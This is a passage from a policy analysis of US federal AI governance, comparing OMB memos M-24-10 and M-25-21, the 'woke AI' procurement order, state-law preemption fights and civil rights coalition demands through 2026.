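| Monitoring | Continuous, with human review and fresh tests at least once a year | Continuous, with tests and periodic human review "where feasible" |
| Human oversight | Staff training and extra human control over significant decisions | Largely the same |
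| Appeal | Human review for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Human review and a chance to appeal for all high-impact AI, when appropriate |
| Notice | When people use the service, and after an adverse decision | None, except in some pilots |
| Opt-out | Where practicable, with exceptions such as fraud detection | None, except in some pilots |
| Discrimination | Compare results across groups, look for proxies, reduce disparities | Describe data on protected groups and possible effects on civil rights; monitor for breaches of civil rights law |
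| Consultation | Duty to consult affected communities | Option for users and the public to send feedback, where appropriate |
| Waivers | Written decision by the Chief AI Officer, yearly recertification, public summary | The same |

Many of the safeguards survived the revocation. Friedler and Selbst find the continuity more striking than the changes, and they stress that agencies must still meet the minimum practices or stop using the AI system. Friedler contributed to the Biden memo, which gives her some reason to see its legacy as lasting, but the texts of the two memos support her. Vought's memo repeats the test for granting a waiver almost word for word. Young's memo had already required public disclosure of waivers, though Brookings describes this as new in 2025.

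Vought strengthened a few safeguards. A named official must now sign to accept the risk of each high-impact system, after seeing the independent reviewer's comments. The right to human review also covers safety-related systems, which it did not under M-24-10.

The loss of notice weakens the right to human review, however. A person who is refused a benefit may ask for a human to review a decision made with AI, but the agency no longer has to tell her that it used AI. Existing law may entitle her to notice of the refusal, and she could search the agency's public inventory, though she would need a reason to look. Bagchi had described this problem of hidden harm in his interviews, and M-25-21 brings it back for people dealing with federal agencies.

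The checks for discrimination also became weaker. In the earlier example, a tool wrongly flags one group's valid benefit claims six times as often as another's. M-24-10 required the agency to look for significant differences of that kind. M-25-21 requires it to test the tool and consider the effects on civil rights, but not to compare error rates between groups. The agency could plausibly report the overall rate of 3 per cent and never find the gap.

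Vought also dropped the duty to reduce disparities that cause "harmful bias" or decrease equity, and referred instead to unlawful discrimination. Some of his other cuts may have been ordinary editing. The new memo has about 9,700 words, down from 14,700, and Friedler and Selbst acknowledge that it is often hard to tell whether a passage was cut for policy reasons or because it seemed redundant. The comparison between groups was not redundant, because no other passage in M-25-21 requires it.

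OMB's memo also no longer advises agencies against using a system unless its benefits meaningfully outweigh its risks. OMB still tells agencies to follow Trump's 2020 order, which has a similar test, but an official who read only the memo would not know about that test.

Two procedural changes could matter as much as the missing safeguards. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could decide that a use on OMB's list of presumed cases did not belong there. Another official can now make that decision and notify the Chief AI Officer, who may overrule it. The list is also shorter and no longer includes election systems, uses in education, emotion detection or child custody recommendations, although any of these could still count as high-impact if it meets the general definition.

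The other change lets an agency skip the minimum practices in a pilot programme if the pilot has "limited scale and duration", the Chief AI Officer certifies it and the agency applies the practices where practicable. People should be able to opt in or out "when possible". Young had encouraged pilots as a last stage of testing, but she did not let agencies skip the safeguards when using AI on real cases. Vought did not define "limited", so a pilot in one large city might qualify even though it could affect a great many claimants.

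### Whether the old rules were a burden

The administration objected to Biden's order mainly because of its effect on companies. In a fact sheet quoted by Route Fifty, it called the order "dangerous" and said that its "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" for companies would stifle innovation. That is an argument against the reporting duties on developers of very large models, but it has little bearing on M-24-10, which bound agencies and affected companies only as their suppliers.

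In a White House release about the memo (2025), Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, said that agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". This is plausible, and people who wanted stronger safeguards could agree with him about procurement. But the minimum practices had been compulsory for only four months, too short a time to explain a gap that had been widening for longer. OMB also kept most of them, which suggests that its own officials did not think testing and impact assessments were the main obstacle.

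Daniel Castro, vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, had told Roll Call that he expected "more concrete definitions of harm" and less attention to diversity and equity. He was right about equity and partly right about definitions. Unlawful discrimination is a more concrete idea than decreased equity because courts and statutes define it. But an agency usually has to measure a disparity before its lawyers can say whether it is unlawful, and Vought removed the instruction to measure. Elsewhere, Vought's language is no more precise than Young's. He defines AI as high-impact if it has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights or safety.

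Nik Marda, a former official in Biden's White House, told Route Fifty in January that Executive Order 14179 looked like an attempt to remove all civil rights protections from the government's use of AI. M-25-21 did not remove all of them.

### The Leadership Conference's objection to M-25-21

Wildgen, a communications manager at the Leadership Conference and the Center, gave the coalition's response in *New Trump Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind*. She accepted that the new memo "reaffirms a commitment to trust, safety, and fairness", but objected that it "leaves out critical language around explicit civil rights enforcement and transparency".

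This is too strong if taken literally. Vought promised "strong safeguards for civil rights" on the first page of M-25-21, and his definition of high-impact AI lists effects on civil rights first. The largest agencies must include civil rights officials on their governance boards. Agencies must still publish inventories, compliance plans and summaries of their waivers, which gives researchers and journalists a fair amount of transparency.

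Wildgen's objection holds up much better if "enforcement" means the steps an agency takes to find and correct discrimination, because Vought cut those back. On transparency, people whose claims an agency rejects have lost the most, since the agency no longer has to tell them that AI was involved. Wildgen would have had a stronger case if she had mentioned the notice, the opt-out and the comparison between groups.

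Much of her post was about Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which was cutting federal staff and spending. She cited reports that DOGE was using AI to decide which public servants to dismiss. Under M-25-21, OMB presumes AI to be high-impact if it is a principal basis for dismissing federal employees. But Vought gave agencies 365 days to apply the minimum practices for such systems, and he rescinded the old practices at once. Under OMB's rules, an agency could therefore run a system in April 2025 that M-24-10 would have required it to switch off in March. For anyone worried about DOGE, that year without binding safeguards was a more immediate problem than the wording Wildgen criticised.

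In IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said that M-25-21 refined what was already in place. He hoped agencies would use the time to build on their existing work rather than throw it out.

### Compliance in 2026

Agencies other than the intelligence agencies had until the one-year deadline of 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. They also had to publish summaries of their waivers by then. The inconsistency that the Federation of American Scientists reported suggests uneven compliance, but does not show how many systems agencies fixed, waived or stopped using.

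Outsiders will find that hard to work out, because agencies must document their compliance but don't have to publish the documents. They must be ready to give OMB the evidence if it asks during its periodic reviews. The public can see the waiver summaries and the yearly inventories. Under the Biden administration's instructions, the inventories included information about each system's risks and what the agency had done about them. Friedler and Selbst were unsure whether OMB would keep asking for that information.

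## Federal purchasing, biased AI and state law in the reply to Trump's later measures

OMB's rules bind agencies, but they can also change what companies sell. In his October 2024 post, Bagchi called the federal government the largest buyer of technology in the United States. He hoped that if the government required civil rights safeguards in the AI it bought, companies would include them in the products they sold to everyone, since making one version is simpler than making two. But he warned that "we can't count on that happening in every case".

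Trump later used federal purchasing for a different purpose. By then Wiley and Montoya-Boyer, Bagchi's successor, were speaking for the coalition. Bagchi does not seem to have commented publicly on the measures they criticised.

### Purchasing as a way to set standards

The federal government spends over $750 billion a year on purchases, and in 2023 it bought more than $100 billion of IT products and services, according to the White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024). The Leadership Conference wanted to use that buying power. On 29 April 2024, it and seven other organisations sent OMB their proposals in *Center for Civil Rights and Technology’s Comments to OMB on AI Procurement* (2024), which listed Bagchi and Torres as the contacts.

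The groups wanted vendors to disclose what their systems could not do, give agencies enough access to test them, and report harms promptly. They wanted agencies to use outside auditors to check compliance and to be able to penalise a vendor or end its contract. They also asked OMB to draft contract language that agencies could copy. They proposed assigning each risk to whichever party could best manage it, so an agency might be liable for how it used a system and the vendor for technical faults. They wrote that purchasing rules "often have a strong influence on markets".

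Young signed OMB's purchasing memo, M-24-18, that September. For rights-impacting AI, agencies had to get enough information from vendors to carry out the minimum practices, according to the copy of the memo in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government*, 2024). Contracts had to require, "where appropriate", discrimination test results from either the vendor or a third party. They could not stop an agency from publishing its own test results. Agencies that ran independent evaluations had to use their own data and, where practicable, keep it from the vendor, which makes it harder to tune a product to the test.

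This gave the coalition much of what it wanted on testing, but Young's exclusions made Bagchi's hope less likely to be met. She left out common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, which companies are most likely to sell unchanged to everyone. His argument works better for specialised software that agencies and private employers both buy, such as hiring tools. Even then, the benefit to private customers depends largely on the contract. They will probably get the better model too if the vendor has to retrain it to remove a disparity, but a vendor that only has to produce a test report can give it to the agency alone.

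The memo's terms for rights-impacting AI took effect on 1 December 2024, and those for most other AI contracts applied to solicitations from 23 March 2025. Vought issued a replacement, M-25-22, 11 days later, on 3 April.

### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, printed as the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It tells agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, that developers have built according to two principles:

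- **Truth-seeking:** a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** a model should be nonpartisan and should not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

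If a vendor breaks these terms and does not fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

Trump gave accuracy as his reason, citing an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, and another model that refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but produced them for other races. A senior official called DEI the "main" target, according to FedScoop's *Trump AI action plan details race with China*. Trump wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate private companies' models but had a duty not to buy biased ones. At the signing, though, he encouraged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology", as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). He seems to have hoped, like Bagchi, that federal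 purchasing would influence the wider market.

Vought turned the principles into instructions for agencies on 11 December 2025, three weeks late, in the Office of Management and Budget's memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. He restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

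These are light demands, and most large developers already publish such documents. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supported the aim of unbiased systems but objected that vendors could evaluate themselves. She also thought the memo gave existing contracts a "free pass". That slightly overstates the problem, because agencies should add the new terms before they extend a contract. But xAI signed an 18-month contract for its model Grok in September 2025, so Grok could go without those terms for 15 of the memo's 24 months. Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had joined others in warning OMB that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, but the government continued to expand its use of the model.

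Hickok's article also bears on Bagchi's argument. xAI charges each agency 42 cents, and OpenAI's contract costs $1. At those prices, a vendor that complies is not doing so for the immediate revenue, although it may want later contracts or the prestige of a federal customer. Hickok adds that companies may be supplying "government versions" of their models. If that is common, Bagchi was wrong to expect companies to prefer making one version for everyone.

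### Two meanings of bias

In a Leadership Conference statement on the day Trump signed the order, Montoya-Boyer called it "a license to discriminate for profit". She said "there is no such thing as woke AI" and distinguished AI that discriminates from AI that "actually works for real people".

She and Trump meant different things by "bias". The coalition considers a model biased if it produces wrong or unjustifiably worse results for some groups of people. The order is mainly about political slant in a model's answers.

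Testing for one does not reveal the other. Suppose an agency shortlists job applicants with an LLM whose developer trained it to label people "qualified" when they resemble past hires, who were mostly white. The coalition gave this example of a biased system in July 2026. Suppose also that 800 applicants could do the job well, 600 of them white and 200 Black. The model shortlists 300 of the white applicants, or half, but only 50 of the Black applicants, or a quarter.

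The vendor then runs the kind of test Vought suggested, asking the model to defend a Democratic policy and a Republican one. The answers are equally good, so the model passes, but the test doesn't measure whether it shortlists fairly. A model that shortlists fairly might also give slanted answers about immigration, so an agency that cares about both has to run both tests. M-26-04 makes the political test optional, and M-25-21 does not require a comparison between groups, so the agency could follow both memos without finding the gap between groups in the shortlist.

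Trump's order would not automatically cover the tool if it were a conventional scoring model instead of an LLM. Many systems that rank job applicants or loan applications use these older models.

The two ideas of bias conflict mainly over how to fix the tool. Both sides should welcome a developer's decision to stop rewarding resemblance to past hires, because it makes the model more accurate. But adding points to every Black applicant's score treats people differently by race, which Trump counts as bias and civil rights law generally forbids. Less drastic fixes are harder to classify. Trump's definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and concepts such as unconscious bias, so a cautious vendor might decide it is safer not to measure or correct racial gaps at all. Montoya-Boyer did not raise this risk, although it is a better objection than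 the ones she made.

She claims that woke AI does not exist but does not address Trump's examples. A model that draws the Founding Fathers as the wrong race when someone wants a historical picture fails her own standard of whether AI works. "License to discriminate" is also an overstatement, because the order leaves civil rights law in place and lists race and sex discrimination among the faults it opposes. But it gives agencies no method for finding discrimination in a tool like the one above.

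### What the AI Action Plan recommended

The White House published its AI Action Plan on the same day. Montoya-Boyer said it "recommends removing any federal safeguards against misinformation, discrimination, or climate impacts". The text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), is narrower and directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove "references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from its AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance. Removing a reference to DEI does not repeal a law against discrimination. The plan also directs the institute to help agencies evaluate AI systems for compliance with existing law.

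She could have made a stronger case from other parts of the plan. It recommends reviewing the Federal Trade Commission's orders against companies and seeking to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Those orders are binding, so cancelling one could remove a protection. The plan also recommends identifying and repealing rules across government that unnecessarily hinder AI, which could include civil rights guidance if an agency considered it a hindrance.

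Montoya-Boyer also said the plan revived efforts to "gut" state and local AI laws. This claim is closer to the plan's text, which advises agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award discretionary funding, and to limit the money if those rules might make it less effective. This would put financial pressure on states, whereas Congress had been considering an outright ban on such rules. However, the plan says the government should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation".

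### State laws and the case against a patchwork

In May 2025 a House committee advanced a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Montoya-Boyer opposed the moratorium in The Leadership Conference's *Center for Civil Rights and Technology Letter Opposing 10-year State AI Moratorium* (2025), calling it a "10-year get out of jail free card" for companies. She objected that Congress would block state laws without having passed its own safeguards. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and supporters later failed to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill.

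On 11 December 2025, the day Vought issued M-26-04, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which builds on Executive Order 14179 of January 2025. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, because preemption has to come from the Constitution, an act of Congress or a rule made under one. Trump instead told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a uniform and "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to AI Law Wiki's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The Justice Department set up a task force to bring the lawsuits.

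Under M-26-04, agencies may ask a vendor whether it has modified a model to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one. That includes state as well as foreign governments, so a company that adjusted its model to satisfy a state discrimination law might have to tell its federal customer.

Wiley, responding for The Leadership Conference, said the coalition could never support a ban on local protections while there were "no federal safeguards to speak of", and asked Congress for comprehensive protections such as the AI Civil Rights Act. Hours before the signing, the coalition had held a press briefing with the attorneys general of New York and New Jersey. Wiley predicted that the order "won't stand up in court", though the government could win against one state's law and lose against another's.

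In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House justified the order by saying that varying state laws create an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". This is a reasonable worry. A company selling hiring software nationwide might face dozens of definitions of discrimination, each with its own tests and notices. A large company can pay lawyers to keep track of them, but a small competitor may not be able to. Some rules may also be impossible to reconcile, for example if one state required a developer to test for racial disparities while another restricted the data needed to do so.

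Companies could avoid some of this cost by building one product that meets the strictest rules. This is Bagchi's purchasing argument applied to a large state instead of the federal government. The coalition would probably welcome the result, but people in other states would then live under rules their own legislatures never passed, which is a fair argument for having Congress decide.

That is not a reason for Congress to block state laws before writing national rules. Wiley's argument on this point is strong. If a state requires employers to tell applicants about automated screening, blocking its law immediately removes a protection and gives applicants nothing in return. But her phrase about federal safeguards is an exaggeration, because federal civil rights law already applies to AI, as Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, points out in the essay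 collection by Akinwumi and colleagues. The country still lacks a federal law requiring companies to test such systems and tell people about them.

### The coalition's demands in 2026

The White House followed the order with a policy framework in March 2026, and the coalition turned to what Congress should pass. On 16 July it sent The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026), with 29 other signatories. One of the commission's three co-chairs was Valerie Foushee, whose bill on AI research Bagchi had praised in 2024. The letter asked for:

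- mandatory bias testing, including independent audits, in housing, jobs, credit, health care and other fields;
- limits on the data companies collect and keep;
- enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general, and a right for individuals to sue;
- disparate impact liability for companies that develop AI and those that use it;
- money for retraining and workforce development;
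- no preemption of state laws.

The groups argued in most detail for disparate impact liability, which they said the administration was trying to eliminate. Without it, the rejected applicants in the hiring example would have to show that someone meant to discriminate, even though the developer may only have copied past decisions. The groups also warned that a company liable only for intentional harm has a reason not to look for problems. This argument is persuasive, but disparate impact liability can also discourage testing, because a company's own results can become evidence against it. That is a good reason to make testing compulsory, as the letter proposed.

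The position on state law had hardened since December, when Wiley objected to banning local protections while federal ones were missing. That objection left room for Congress to replace state laws with strong federal safeguards. The July letter rejected any preemption language, even in a comprehensive federal law, so federal rules would be a minimum that states could exceed. This protects people if the federal law is weak, but it gives almost nothing to companies worried about a patchwork of state laws.

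Some members of Congress sought a compromise in a 2026 House bill that distinguished between developing a model and deploying it, and aimed to preempt state rules on development. The Tech Oversight Project's *Preemption Poison Pills, Big Tech's Failing LGBTQ+ Safety Record*, a campaign newsletter, warned that companies could use the bill's broad definition of development to challenge rules on chatbots and catastrophic risks. The same problem could arise with bias testing, because requiring a developer to test a hiring model before selling it might count as regulating development, even though requiring an employer to check the tool it uses clearly concerns deployment.

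The coalition supported its letter with a survey of 1,000 adults, reported in The Leadership Conference's *New Poll Shows Overwhelming Support for Policies Preventing AI Discrimination and Bias* (2026). In the survey, 75 per cent wanted companies to prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate, and 66 per cent supported testing such systems for racial and gender bias before use. A company could hardly prove that its AI does not discriminate without testing it, so the wording probably accounts for some of the support. Both figures are clear majorities, even allowing for the 3.1-point margin of error. But none of the published headline results covered the points in dispute, which are preemption and whether safeguards are worth higher costs.

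On 5 August the Center and seven other groups criticised a Senate committee for taking up technology bills without civil rights protections. In The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026), they acknowledged that the bills would improve privacy for people under 18 but called the session "a missed opportunity". They asked for "a national standard", presumably meaning a minimum, given the July letter.

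The coalition does not seem to have responded to Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would work with the government before releasing such models, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. Much of the order is about cybersecurity. Neither the July letter nor the August statement mentions the order, perhaps because the coalition was focused on systems that make decisions about jobs, homes and loans.

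In September 2026 the Center published the essay collection for civil and human rights groups that want to work on technology policy. In her opening letter, Montoya-Boyer wrote that technology companies need to see civil rights as "a catalyst for growth". She offered no figures for this, and some safeguards will cost a company more than they earn. Burrows was more practical, urging employers to question vendors before buying AI tools, test the tools on their own data and keep monitoring them. This applies Bagchi's purchasing idea to private buyers, though each has far less bargaining power than the federal government. Burrows expected vendors to withhold most proprietary details.
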